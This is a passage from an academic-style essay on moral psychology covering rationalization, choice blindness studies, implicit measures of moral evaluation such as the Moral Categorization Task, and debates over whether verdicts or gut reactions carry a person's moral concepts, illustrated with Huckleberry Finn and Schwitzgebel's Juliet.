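Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, in a commentary published with Cushman's article, agree that rationalization is an adaptation but think it mainly serves to protect people's reputations. They argue that if its function were to improve decisions, it shouldn't depend much on who is watching, yet people rationalize less when they act in private. They also cite experiments in which asking people to justify their choices made the choices worse but easier to defend. In another experiment, having to give reasons made participants in Hong Kong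 more likely to choose a compromise option and those in the United States less likely to, in line with each culture's values.

Altay and Mercier argue that even if rationalizations are for other people's benefit, people have a reason to act on them later, because a justification is also a commitment. Someone who says he gave money because people in need deserve help implies that he would give again, and he will lose credibility if he doesn't.

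They also point out that other animals act on instinct and habit, so if rationalization improved decisions, it would be strange for only humans to do it. But Cushman cites evidence that some other primates change their preferences to match their choices, and that people do so even when they can't remember what they chose. Concern for reputation doesn't easily explain either finding.

On both accounts, a rationalization can affect what people do next, but the accounts differ on when. If Altay and Mercier are right, people stick to their reasons mainly when someone who heard those reasons might notice if they didn't. Altay and Mercier also claim that rationalizing changes only explicit beliefs, the ones people can share with others. If so, Maria might talk herself into a stricter view of lying and still have the same implicit evaluation of it.

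Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach accept Cushman's account of norms and instincts but not of habits. When a habit works, they say, the person already has the relevant belief and desire. Someone who flips a switch on entering a dark room wants light and knows how to get it, so he doesn't have to invent a belief or desire. If he does the same in a room where a baby is sleeping, the habit has misfired. Cushman's best answer is that people can forget what taught them a habit, just as they can remember liking a restaurant without remembering what they ate. The objection doesn't affect his example from Fiji, which concerns a norm.

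### A week after false feedback

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) used choice blindness to test whether the reasons people invent for an opinion they never expressed have a lasting effect. They asked 140 people at Lund University to rate 12 political proposals, such as returning control of schools from local authorities to the state, on a scale from 0 to 100. A tablet then displayed four of each person's answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only confirmed the answers, while the others also explained them. All participants rated the proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later, before learning that some answers had been changed.

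Participants accepted 51.6% of the altered answers. When they rated the proposals in those answers again a few minutes later, 73% of the new ratings were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original ones. After a week, 41% still were. For answers that participants had corrected or the tablet hadn't altered, the figure was between 10% and 12% both times.

These percentages probably overstate the effect, because people tended to accept alterations to answers they had been less confident about, and such opinions may change more easily. A fairer comparison includes every altered answer, whether or not the person accepted it, since the tablet chose at random which answers to alter. The researchers' estimates imply that the alteration moved people's ratings by about 13 points after a few minutes and still by about 5 points after a week.

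Giving reasons seemed to strengthen the effect. Accepting an alteration, rather than correcting it, was associated with a shift a few minutes later of about 17 points among people who had only confirmed their answers and about 26 points among those who had explained them. But this comparison also depends on who accepted the alterations. Across all the altered answers, explaining made no significant difference. Strandberg and colleagues report that they fully replicated their findings with another 232 people, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't remove the selection problem.

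It also isn't clear what persisted, since some participants may have been persuaded by their own arguments while others may just have remembered where the mark was on the scale. The proposals were about public policy, and moral verdicts might be more or less stable than opinions about policy.

### When the reason comes late

Jefferson discusses an example from the philosopher Summers. A man gives money to a beggar because he is afraid of him, but tells himself that it is good to help people in need. When he meets someone else in need around the corner, he feels some pressure to give again, to find a difference between the two people, or to qualify his principle by adding "when I have spare cash." A principle that had nothing to do with his first gift may well be the reason for a second.

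Bad principles can take hold in the same way. A person who excuses a small lie by saying that everyone lies may later find it easier to excuse a bigger one. Jefferson expects these effects to be strongest when a rationalization is also a confabulation, because the person then believes that the principle actually motivated them. She supports this with argument rather than an experiment, although she cites a study in which children became tidier when told that they were tidy than when told that tidiness was important.

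Suppose Maria condemned Daniel's lie because she was cross about the rent, and thought of Ana's trust only afterwards. Her stated reason does not explain why she condemned the lie that evening. A month later, she hears that a friend she likes has told a similar lie to someone who trusted him. If she condemns this lie too, and would have excused it had there been no trust to betray, then the reason is now helping to produce her verdict. It passes the tests of causal role and projection here, although it would have failed the causal test in Daniel's case. If she instead excuses her friend and finds another principle to justify doing so, her talk of trust was probably just a defense of her verdict on Daniel.

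We can't tell whether a reason belongs to someone's moral concept just by knowing that it came after the verdict. We have to see how they use it later, and there is little direct evidence about that. Uhlmann and colleagues used a second case almost identical to the first, and Strandberg and colleagues repeated the same questions. A better experiment would have people justify one verdict and then, weeks later, judge a new case in which that justification conflicts with their gut reaction.

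## Implicit measures of moral evaluation

To run that experiment, researchers would have to measure people's gut reactions separately from what they say. Psychologists have several tests for this, but most measure whether people react well or badly to something, not whether they think it is wrong.

The best-known implicit measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words into four categories using only two keys. Suppose a psychologist wants to compare Maria's reactions to her two flatmates, Daniel and Ana. In one round, Maria presses the left key for Daniel's name and for unpleasant words such as "poison", and the right key for Ana's name and for pleasant words such as "sunshine". In another round, the names swap keys, so Daniel's name shares a key with the pleasant words. If Maria is faster in the first round, the psychologist infers that she associates unpleasant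 things more with Daniel than with Ana. She might get this score because she dislikes Daniel, or because she likes them both but likes Ana more. She doesn't judge anything Daniel has done at any point in the test.

In the affect misattribution procedure, the psychologist briefly shows Maria a prime, such as the words "lying to a friend", followed by a Chinese character that she can't read. Maria has to ignore the prime and say whether the character looks pleasant or unpleasant, so here too she gives no opinion about lying. People tend to find the character less pleasant after a prime they dislike, because they mistake their reaction to the prime for a reaction to the character.

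Both tests can also pick up bad feelings other than disapproval. Payne and Cameron's *Divided Minds, Divided Morals* cites a 2006 experiment in which people's IAT scores could show bias "against" a group either because they disliked it or because they sympathized with its history of oppression. Someone might likewise associate torture victims with unpleasant words out of pity. Researchers can test for more specific emotions. In one study the paper describes, people saw either a white American or a Middle Eastern face and then guessed whether a Chinese character meant "anger" or, in another part of the task, whether it meant "fear". Those whose answers suggested anger at the Middle Eastern faces were more likely to support attacking Iran, while those whose answers suggested fear tended to support defensive measures. But a person can be angry or afraid without thinking that anyone has done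 wrong.

### A task that asks what is wrong

Cameron, Payne and colleagues (2016), in *Implicit moral evaluations*, tried to solve this problem with the Moral Categorization Task, in which the answer itself is a moral judgment. On each trial, a yellow word (the prime) appears for a tenth of a second, followed by a short blank and then a blue word (the target). Participants have to ignore the prime and press one key if the target names a morally wrong act and another if it doesn't. The wrong acts included murder, torture, theft, betrayal and lying. The neutral words included baking, golf, poetry and whistling.

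People can easily tell that an act like baking isn't wrong, so the researchers used a deadline to force mistakes. In the first experiment, 65 students had 400, 500 or 800 milliseconds to answer, and saw a large red X if they took too long. With 400 milliseconds, they called neutral acts wrong 47% of the time after a prime that named a wrong act, such as "murder", and 34% of the time after a neutral prime. Primes that named wrong acts also made them less likely to miss a target that was wrong (22%, against 34% after neutral primes).

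The researchers call this influence unintentional because participants were trying to ignore the prime, though trying may not help much. The task is modeled partly on one in which people see a Black or a white face and then quickly decide whether an object is a gun or a tool. Payne and Cameron report that people in that task mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face, whatever their instructions. People asked to avoid using race were as biased as those asked to use it, and more biased than those asked simply to ignore the faces.

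### What goes into a mistake

The number of mistakes isn't a good measure of implicit evaluation on its own, because people also make mistakes when they are slow or when they press "wrong" whenever they are unsure. Cameron and colleagues used a multinomial model to separate these influences. In a model of this kind, each answer results from one of several processes, and researchers estimate the probability of each process from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Their model has three:

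- *I*, intentional judgment, is the probability that a person judges the target correctly, as instructed.
- *U*, unintentional judgment, is the probability that the person's evaluation of the prime decides the answer when intentional judgment fails.
- *B*, response bias, is the probability that the person answers "wrong" when both of these fail.

Suppose Maria sees "murder" and then "baking". With probability *I*, she judges baking correctly and presses "not wrong". If she doesn't, which has probability 1 − *I*, her evaluation of murder may take over and make her press "wrong". The probability of a mistake by this route is (1 − *I*)*U*. If her evaluation of murder doesn't take over either, she guesses, and guesses "wrong" with probability *B*. The probability of a mistake by this second route is (1 − *I*)(1 − *U*)*B*. Adding the two gives:

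P(error after a wrong prime) = (1 − *I*)*U* + (1 − *I*)(1 − *U*)*B*

If *I* is 0.6, *U* is 0.3 and *B* is 0.5, this comes to 0.12 + 0.14 = 0.26.

Now suppose the prime is "farming". In the general version of the model, a neutral prime pushes people toward "not wrong" just as strongly as a wrong prime pushes them toward "wrong". Her evaluation of farming can therefore only help Maria with "baking", and she makes a mistake only by guessing:

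P(error after a neutral prime) = (1 − *I*)(1 − *U*)*B*

With the same numbers, this is 0.14. The two error rates differ by (1 − *I*)*U*, or 0.12, which is how often her evaluation of murder determined her answer.

However, Cameron and colleagues analyzed their data with a slightly different version, which assumes that neutral primes have no influence and sets *U* to zero after them. Maria then guesses whenever intentional judgment fails, so her error rate after "farming" is (1 − *I*)*B*, or 0.20. The difference between her error rates after "murder" and "farming" shrinks to (1 − *I*)*U*(1 − *B*), or 0.06, because half the time her evaluation of murder leads to the answer she would have guessed anyway. Anyone comparing the published estimates with the error rates needs this version. For the 400-millisecond group, the estimates were 0.32 for *I*, 0.35 for *U* and 0.51 for *B*, which imply error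 rates of 46% after primes like "murder" and 35% after neutral primes. The students' actual rates were 47% and 34%.

When students had 800 milliseconds instead of 400, *I* rose from 0.32 to 0.76, but *U* hardly changed, going from 0.35 to 0.38. If the model is right, extra time didn't weaken the students' reaction to "murder", but that reaction determined their answers less often. However, each group had only about 20 students, and the margin of error for *U* in the 800-millisecond group ran from 0.23 to 0.54, so a moderate change could easily have gone unnoticed.

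The model fitted the data well, which shows that the answers could have come about in this way, but not that they did. For example, the researchers assumed, because similar models had worked for similar tasks, that unintentional judgment matters only when intentional judgment fails. They also say that the model alone doesn't establish whether either process is conscious.

### Murder and cancer

The first experiment couldn't show that the students were reacting to the wrongness of murder, because "murder" is also an unpleasant word. In three further experiments, Cameron and colleagues added primes such as "cancer", "rabies" and "nightmare", which name things that are bad but not immoral. They chose words that people in earlier research had rated about as unpleasant and arousing as the wrong acts, though the merely negative words were slightly more unpleasant and more arousing.

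The table shows how often students called a neutral act wrong after each kind of prime, and the estimates of *U*.

| Experiment | Errors after wrong primes | Errors after negative primes | Errors after neutral primes | *U*, wrong primes | *U*, negative primes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (100 students) | 41% | 37% | 33% | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Third (49 students analyzed) | 49% | 45% | 39% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
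| Fourth (58 students) | 33% | 29% | 24% | 0.22 | 0.12 |

*U* was higher for wrong acts than for merely negative words each time, although the difference in the third experiment narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .054). So the task seems to detect something more than unpleasantness. Still, the merely negative words produced at least half the increase in errors that wrong acts did. If Maria reacted strongly to "lying" on this task, much of her reaction might not be specific to morality.

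The students also had trouble when the negative words were the targets. In the second experiment, they pressed "morally wrong" for words like "cancer" and "nightmares" more than half the time. The model didn't fit the data until the researchers left these trials out. People apparently struggle to separate what is bad from what is morally wrong when they have half a second to answer, even if the question is explicitly about morality.

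The higher *U* has another possible explanation. "Murder" is closely connected in meaning with "wrong", so it might make people more likely to press the "wrong" key even if they don't personally care about murder. The third experiment partly addressed this. Each student typed in two acts or issues that violated their own core moral beliefs, and the researchers used one as a prime and the other as a target. Their own examples affected their answers about as much as the standard list did (*U* was 0.28). But many students chose murder, rape, cheating or lying, which were on the standard list or close to it. They had also just typed the word in answer to a question about what is morally wrong, which would have strengthened its connection with the "wrong" key.

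In the fourth experiment, the researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Within about a tenth of a second of a mistake, people's brains typically produce a signal that researchers associate with noticing errors or conflict. Students whose signal was stronger when they wrongly condemned a neutral act after a wrong prime also had higher *I*. This supports the idea that *I* reflects deliberate control, but it provides little evidence about *U*, the part meant to measure implicit moral evaluation.

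Better evidence about *U* comes from questionnaires. People with psychopathic tendencies can often say correctly which acts are wrong but behave badly anyway. If this is because they lack an inner reaction, they should have a lower *U*. Across 235 students from the first four experiments, *U* for wrong primes was lower in those who scored higher for psychopathic tendencies (a correlation of −.20). It was higher in those who said that being moral was important to who they were (.24) and in those who expected to feel guilty after doing wrong (.17). *U* for merely negative primes had no statistically significant correlation with any of these. This pattern would be surprising if *U* only reflected which words go together. But the correlations are small and the questionnaires relied on students' own descriptions of themselves, so the best evidence that the task measures something moral is that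 its results agree a little with what people say.

### Voters in North Carolina

The researchers ran the last experiment outside polling places on May 8, 2012, when North Carolina voted on Amendment One, a proposal to define marriage as between one man and one woman. They analyzed answers from 63 people who had just voted, 29 for the amendment and 34 against. This time, the primes included "gay marriage" and "same-sex marriage".

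People who had voted for the amendment called neutral acts wrong 8% of the time after gay marriage primes and 3% of the time after neutral primes. Those who had voted against it did so 5% of the time after either kind of prime. *U* for gay marriage was 0.71 among supporters of the amendment and 0.10 among opponents, which looks like a very large difference. According to the paper's abstract, people who voted for the amendment had stronger unintentional judgments about gay marriage.

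The evidence for this is weak. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .087), as the researchers acknowledge. They allowed 600 milliseconds for each judgment, but many voters took longer, so people made few mistakes of any kind. Each person judged a neutral act after a gay marriage prime only 15 times, so the gap between 8% and 3% is less than one extra mistake per supporter. *U* is a probability, but the margin of error for the supporters' *U* ran from below 0 to well above 1.

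Among the amendment's opponents, *U* was close to zero even for words such as "murder" and "rape", and the two groups differed more clearly on these words than on gay marriage. People who voted against the amendment surely object to murder, so probably either the task didn't work well outside the laboratory or the two groups approached it differently. Some of the apparent difference on gay marriage could have the same cause.

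After the task, the researchers asked people to rate how morally wrong gay marriage was on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings were strongly related to how people had voted (p < .001). This comparison slightly favors the stated ratings over the task, since voters had already told the researchers how they voted and may have wanted to be consistent. Even so, the stated ratings matched people's votes much better than the implicit evaluations did.

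### How closely scores match what people say

There is much more research on other implicit measures. Nosek (2005), in *Moderators of the Relationship Between Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*, compared people's implicit and stated preferences for 57 pairs of things. The correlation was significantly positive for 52 of the pairs and averaged .36, which means that one measure accounts for about 13% of the variance in the other. People who say they prefer one thing to another therefore tend to show the same preference on an implicit test, but there are many exceptions.

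Nosek found that implicit and explicit evaluations agreed less when people were more concerned about how they presented themselves. The evaluations agreed more when people felt strongly, when liking one thing implied disliking another (as with gun control and gun rights), and when people thought their view was unusual. It's hard to say what this predicts for moral judgments, because people often feel strongly about right and wrong, which should increase agreement, but they also care about seeming to have the right views, which should reduce it.

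People may be sincere about their views even when the measures disagree. Nosek gives the example of a white store owner who has a negative reaction to a Black customer, rejects it as unfair and tries to replace it with a more positive response. He may well mean what he then says, even though it differs from his first reaction.

A low correlation can also result from a noisy test. If Maria took the same test twice and got very different scores, neither could match her stated views closely, even if her implicit evaluations agreed with them.

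### Machery's anomalies

The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks problems of this kind are serious enough to undermine the whole field. In *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research* (2021), he argued that after decades of work there are still doubts about what implicit measures measure, how reliable they are, how well they predict behavior, and whether whatever they measure affects behavior. In *How should we think about implicit measures and their empirical "anomalies"?* (2022), Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva accepted most of the findings but argued that they are a problem only for people who expected implicit measures to reveal stable, unconscious attitudes.

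Gawronski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reliability. A test is internally consistent if its parts agree with each other on a single occasion, and stable if people get similar scores on different occasions. The IAT and the affect misattribution procedure are quite internally consistent, but people's scores on them are only moderately stable at best. Gawronski and colleagues argue that scores vary because the tests measure what is on a person's mind at the time, which depends on the situation. They cite evidence that scores become much more stable when the test shows its targets in the same meaningful context each time.

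This defense doesn't cover every test. Gawronski and colleagues call the internal consistency of the evaluative priming task unsatisfactory. That task times how quickly people classify words as pleasant or unpleasant after seeing a prime. The Moral Categorization Task also relies on primes, and Cameron and colleagues gave it to each person only once, so we don't know whether someone with a high *U* this week would have a high *U* next month. If *U* varied a lot, it would be a poor guide to a moral concept that a person is supposed to apply from one case to the next. The choice blindness experiments showed that stated opinions aren't perfectly stable either, but in those experiments someone had tampered with people's answers.

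Implicit measures also predict behavior rather weakly. Gawronski and colleagues cite four meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and accept that all four found weak relationships. In *Understanding Implicit Bias*, Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski grant that the low average correlations are a challenge but think the research is still worth pursuing. One reason is that a low average can include cases in which a measure predicts well. According to Payne and Cameron, early studies found that white people's implicit test scores predicted their eye contact, seating distance and speech errors with a Black partner, while their stated attitudes predicted how favorably they rated the partner. If this holds generally, implicit measures should best predict what people do without thinking, and stated views should best predict what they do deliberately.

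The evidence for this is mixed. One of the meta-analyses found the pattern when it compared behaviors within the same study, but not across studies. Machery put little weight on the favorable results because the researchers hadn't registered their predictions in advance. Gawronski and colleagues replied that most of the studies he relied on weren't preregistered either. They suggest that comparisons across studies miss the pattern because researchers often observe a spontaneous behavior only once, which makes it hard to predict.

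Even when an implicit measure predicts behavior, the result can be hard to interpret. In a study of doctors that Payne and Cameron describe, scores on race IATs predicted which doctors would give patients with suspected heart disease a drug to dissolve blood clots. But the doctors with high bias scores treated Black and white patients about equally, while those with low scores gave the drug more often to Black patients. Since doctors in the study were also more likely to diagnose heart disease in the Black patients, it isn't obvious which group of doctors treated patients fairly.

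### Changing the score

To show that an implicit evaluation causes behavior, and doesn't just correlate with it, researchers need to change the evaluation and see whether behavior changes too. In 2019, Forscher and colleagues published a meta-analysis of studies that had tried to change people's scores on implicit measures. Changes in the scores didn't seem to explain any changes in behavior.

Gawronski and colleagues reasonably reply that a score is only a sign of what is going on in someone's mind, and that many things can affect it. A researcher might change how someone performs on a test without changing the evaluation behind it, just as holding a thermometer under a hot tap raises the reading without warming the room. This explains why the finding doesn't prove that implicit evaluations have no influence on behavior, but it gives us no reason to think they have much. Defenders of implicit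 evaluations still need to find a way to change the evaluation itself and then show that behavior changes as a result.

The causal evidence from the Moral Categorization Task has a different limitation. Cameron and colleagues chose the primes at random, so we can be fairly confident that seeing "murder" caused some students to call baking wrong. But the students would have corrected this mistake if they'd had another half second. The test of causal role requires evidence that their reaction to the word "murder" is what makes them judge murder wrong when they have time to think, and the task doesn't provide it.

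Machery answered this reply in 2022, arguing that the field had failed at its original aim of measuring hidden attitudes reliably and validly. But both sides think there is no good evidence that people have two separate attitudes toward the same thing, one that shows up on implicit measures and one that they report. If they are right, Maria draws on the same knowledge and feelings about lying whether she has half a second to respond or a minute, even though her responses differ.

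Even the claim that implicit measures get around people's wish to look good is now in doubt. Cameron and colleagues wrote that their task captures moral reactions relatively free of this influence. One of them, Michael Inzlicht, has since become much more skeptical. He writes in *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle* that scores on implicit tests change with the experimenter's race and with whether people take the test in public or in private, and that people can fake their scores. If so, a psychologist can't assume that Maria's implicit score is less influenced by her wish to look good than her answer to a direct question.

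### Meaning to do harm

Psychologists have often thought that implicit evaluations come from simple associations, formed when someone repeatedly encounters a thing together with something good or bad. Such evaluations would be a poor basis for moral judgment. They would be negative for a driver who hit someone by accident, because he is associated with an injury, but might not be for someone who attempted murder and failed because the gun jammed.

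In *Implicit evaluations of moral agents reflect intent and outcome* (2020), Benedek Kurdi and colleagues tested whether implicit evaluations are really so crude, in two studies with 826 participants in total. In the first, each participant learned about a person who had caused harm by accident, tried to cause harm and failed, or caused harm on purpose. An IAT then compared their reactions to this person with their reactions to someone harmless. The second study varied intent and outcome independently. Implicit evaluations were more negative when the person had caused a bad outcome, and also when the person had only intended one. Stated evaluations are known to follow the same pattern.

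Participants had to infer the person's intention because they couldn't see it. Their implicit evaluations reflected that inference, which is hard to explain if such evaluations come only from simple associations. This fits Pizarro, Bloom and Railton's argument that a fast reaction can contain the results of earlier thinking. It also makes it more plausible that accepting a counter-argument could change an implicit evaluation. If Maria learned that Daniel had really liked the jacket, she might stop reacting badly to him, because she would no longer think he had meant to deceive anyone.

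But an IAT can only show that people reacted more or less negatively. The researchers knew that intent mattered because they had varied it between groups, but they couldn't have told from one participant's score whether that participant was reacting to an intention, an injury or both. A negative reaction to someone who caused harm by accident might mean only that the participant found the accident upsetting. If asked directly, the participant could say that the accident was terrible but not that person's fault.

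### Predicting one's own score

To test whether implicit evaluations are unconscious, as many people assume, Hahn and colleagues (2014) asked people to predict their own results on IATs about five social groups before taking them. The predictions were surprisingly accurate. Accuracy depended little on whether the researchers described the tests as measuring true attitudes or associations learned from the surrounding culture, or on how much experience people already had with the tests. Across 17 exact replications, all run or closely supervised by the original author, the average correlation between a person's predictions and results was .56 after correction for measurement error. Predictions were less accurate in online studies (.37).

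People might have made good predictions just by knowing which groups most people react badly to, so Nisbett and Wilson's standard for self-knowledge applies here. In one study, Hahn and colleagues found evidence that people predicted better than this general knowledge would allow and had some insight into their own reactions. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) extends the finding to other implicit measures and methods of prediction.

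People could still have worked out their answers without observing their reactions directly. Someone who knows that she holds conservative views, and that conservatives tend to get certain scores, could predict her own score better than a stranger. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris point out in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes* that the earlier tests all used familiar targets, such as racial groups, about which people already had plenty of information. A stricter test would use attitudes that the experimenters had just created.

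*Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* reports large experiments of this kind. On average, people's predictions resembled their stated attitudes more than their implicit ones. Predictions correlated with implicit scores much more strongly among people whose implicit and stated attitudes agreed (0.38, where 0 means no relationship) than among those whose attitudes differed (0.11). This suggests that people often predict their implicit reactions by consulting their opinions, which works well only when the two match. However, people may know a reaction they have had for years better than one an experimenter produced a few minutes earlier, so the stricter test could underestimate what they know about their reactions to familiar things.

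People may be aware of their implicit evaluations. Maria might know that she would react badly to Daniel's name this week, and attribute this to the rent. She could then set the reaction aside when she judges his lie, or at least try to. People seem least able to do this when their reactions and opinions differ, which is also when it matters most which of the two reflects their moral concept.

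## Do verdicts or inner evaluations carry the moral concept?

When people's reactions and opinions differ, there is a tempting argument that the reactions show what they really think is wrong:

1. A person's moral concept is whatever fixes how they sort acts into wrong, permissible and good.
2. What people say often doesn't fix how they sort.
3. Their inner evaluations do fix it.
4. So their inner evaluations carry the concept, and what they say often doesn't.

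Premise 1 is too broad, because some things that affect how people sort are not part of their concepts. Shoppers more often called stockings the best when they were on the right, but nobody thinks that being on the right was part of their concept of quality. They misapplied that concept. If a concept were whatever determined how people sort, nobody could misapply their own concept, because whatever caused a mistake would count as part of it.

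We can repair the premise by saying that a concept determines how a person sorts cases when nothing interferes, but the two sides may disagree about what counts as interference. A defender of verdicts might count anything the person would disregard on reflection. A defender of inner evaluations might say that reflection itself interferes, as Haidt suspected it does when interviewers press people for reasons. Both can agree that hypnosis and bitter drinks interfere, so the repaired premise is reasonable, but it doesn't favor either side.

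Premise 2 conflates reasons, principles and verdicts. The evidence supports it well for stated reasons, and it holds for some stated principles, such as Maria's claim that lying is wrong. It doesn't hold for all principles, since most people in the study of three principles could state the one about actions and omissions.

Nobody has shown that verdicts are a bad guide to how a person sorts cases. A verdict is itself an act of sorting, so showing this would require a better measure of how the person sorts. Verdicts shift with the order of the cases and sometimes with the race of the victim, but the researchers who found this didn't find another measure that sorted the same cases more consistently. Unreliable verdicts are a good reason to collect more verdicts, in different orders and on different days, but not much reason to switch to reaction times.

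Premise 3 is true if "inner evaluation" means whatever inside Maria produces her verdicts, since something must, but then her verdicts express that evaluation and don't conflict with it. The argument challenges verdicts only if the term means the fast reactions that psychologists measure, and if those reactions are specific to morality and govern what people judge when they have time to think. This hasn't been shown. The best task for measuring these reactions also picked up a good deal of reaction to mere unpleasantness, and it showed only that a reaction to one word could cause a hasty mistake about another.

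### The argument for verdicts and avowals

An opposing argument covers avowals as well as verdicts. An avowal is a sincere statement of what one thinks or values, such as "I think honesty matters."

1. To have a moral concept is to be answerable for how one applies it, by giving reasons, treating like cases alike and accepting correction.
2. People are answerable for their verdicts and avowals in this way.
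3. They aren't answerable for their fast reactions.
4. So verdicts and avowals carry the concept.

If Maria says that Daniel was wrong to lie, Ana can point out that Maria told the same lie last month. Maria then has to find a difference between the cases or take something back. But nobody would ask her to justify pressing a key 40 milliseconds faster after the word "lying". Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* cites several philosophers who hold that an avowal commits people to regulating their later behavior. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes, but rejects, a similar view about belief. On that view, people whose words and behavior conflict believe what they say, because only conscious and linguistic processes are intelligent enough to count as believing.

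The choice blindness experiments raise a difficulty for this argument. A man in a Swedish park might say that the government should never read people's e-mail and, minutes later, argue that it should, which makes it unclear what he was committed to. A defender could reply that his first answer still committed him, just as a broken promise was still a promise. That seems right, and it explains what he owes to people who relied on that answer. But it doesn't explain what guides him when he judges the next case, and whatever carries the moral concept is supposed to provide that guidance.

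Premise 3 also exaggerates how much more closely avowals follow the evidence than automatic responses do. Schwitzgebel points out that when he starts parking in a new lot, the direction he automatically walks after work changes too, sometimes at once. He also suspects that many liberals would be very slow to change their avowed belief in racial equality if good evidence against it appeared.

*Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* sets out a more radical objection, based on Carruthers's work. On this view, what we call conscious thoughts are mostly inner speech, which affects behavior only by helping to form unconscious beliefs and desires. If so, Maria's avowals can't be her moral beliefs. But that wouldn't make her fast reactions any more likely to be her moral beliefs, because an unconscious belief that lying is wrong could differ from a flash of distaste just as much as a conscious belief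 could.

### Huckleberry Finn

A famous case of this conflict comes from Mark Twain's 1884 novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy, is traveling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach free territory, Huck's conscience starts to trouble him. He asks himself what Jim's owner ever did to deserve such bad treatment from him, and he is appalled when Jim says he will have his own children stolen if their owner won't sell them. Huck sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, while Jim calls after him that he is the best friend Jim ever had. Two slave hunters then ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and says, "He's white." He returns to the raft certain that he has done wrong.

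Bennett (1974) argues in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* that sympathy, by which he means any kind of fellow-feeling, isn't a moral judgment. A mother may feel terrible about handing her screaming child to a doctor without thinking that she shouldn't. Huck's reasons are all on the side of conscience. He never thinks that friendship gives Jim a claim on him, or that a person can't be property. Jim's words just make him feel sick. On this reading, Huck judges that helping Jim is wrong, and the feeling that stops him from acting on that judgment contains no verdict. A defender of inner evaluations might instead say that Huck's real morality is in his feeling for Jim, and that his conscience only repeats what Missouri taught him.

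Bennett discusses Heinrich Himmler, who directed the Nazi murder of the Jews. Himmler praised his men for remaining "decent fellows" while carrying out the killings, but he himself suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to an inner division. If people's reactions carried their moral concepts, we might have to say that Himmler really thought the killings were wrong. It seems more accurate to say that he thought they were right and found them hard to bear. Huck's case makes this harder to see because his feelings are so much better than his principles that it's easy to side with them.

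The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck's reaction involves more than feeling. According to Clarke (2020) in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, she argues that Huck has spent weeks taking in evidence that Jim is a person just like him, without ever thinking it through. In her view, Huck can't betray Jim because he has come to see him as a person, and he deserves moral praise because he is responding to what makes helping Jim right. Arpaly contrasts Huck with an extremist who decides not to kill a woman only because she is Jewish like him. The extremist does the right thing, but his reason has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

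If Arpaly is right, an inner state can track moral reasons that the person's verdict misses, and such a state is a much better candidate for carrying a moral concept than a burst of sympathy. But Clarke argues that the rest of the novel doesn't support her reading. When Jim is later locked in a cabin, Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him, but they spend three weeks acting out Tom's idea of a romantic escape. They fill the cabin with rats and snakes, and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck is pleased with how well that worked. He had earlier felt sorry for the owner of Jim's children, but not for the children. Near the end, he explains Jim's goodness by deciding that Jim is "white inside", which makes Jim an exception and doesn't change Huck's view of other enslaved people.

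Clarke suggests instead that Huck lied to the slave hunters because he had come to feel that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other slaves. This explains the lie just as well as Arpaly's account does. It is therefore hard to infer a moral concept from a reaction, since we can't tell from one act whether Huck has recognized Jim as a person or made an exception for a friend. The difference appears only in new cases, and Huck's reaction does badly on the projection test because it doesn't extend even to Jim's family. We can't learn from a novel how often real people are like Huck, but Clarke cites psychologists and philosophers who argue that ordinary empathy is similarly partial.

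Bennett gives sympathy an important role in correcting principles. He thinks the poet Wilfred Owen gave up the idea that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country because of what he felt in the First World War, though Bennett admits he can't document the change in detail. The correction test is whether a feeling responds to argument, but Owen's feeling seems to have supplied the argument. Huck could also have used his feelings to correct his principles, but he concluded that morality was too much trouble and that he would do whatever came "handiest at the time". Clarke thinks this refusal to deliberate is why Huck's feelings never changed his view of slavery.

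### Juliet

Schwitzgebel's best-known example is Juliet, an imaginary white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet when she looks around a new class, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student says something clever than when a white student does, and her grading is biased in the same way. When hiring, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

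Does Juliet believe that the races are equally intelligent? Schwitzgebel discusses four answers that other philosophers have given to questions of this kind:

- She believes what she avows, and her reactions are something other than belief. Schwitzgebel objects that this separates thoughtful from automatic responses too sharply, since people reason partly by habit and often react intelligently.
- She believes what her reactions suggest. This ignores how she argues and reasons, and what she concludes when she considers all the evidence.
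- She switches between the two beliefs. But then it's unclear what she believes while mowing the lawn, and she can have a racist reaction at the very moment she is sincerely judging that the races are equal.
- She believes both. Schwitzgebel thinks this only causes confusion until someone explains in which respects she believes each.

His own answer is that Juliet is in between believing in equality and not believing in it. He takes a belief to be a cluster of dispositions. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so, skate carefully, warn other people and feel nervous. Juliet has only some of the dispositions that go with believing in equality. He thinks we should describe which ones she has, as we would describe when a computer crashes if it did so only after a print job, instead of insisting on a yes or no.

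Schwitzgebel also has a practical reason for this view. If we say that people believe whatever they sincerely say they believe, they can too easily regard themselves as free of prejudice once they have the right opinions. This is a good reason to pay attention to Juliet's reactions, but it doesn't show that her reactions reveal her beliefs better than her arguments do.

If Juliet writes that someone's good essay is mediocre, her verdict agrees with her gut reactions but conflicts with her general claim about equality. Maria's verdicts similarly don't fit her principle about lying. People often take cases like Juliet's to show a conflict between words and gut feelings, but here a stated verdict conflicts with a stated principle. Her case therefore counts against relying on stated principles, and it is less clear that it counts against verdicts.

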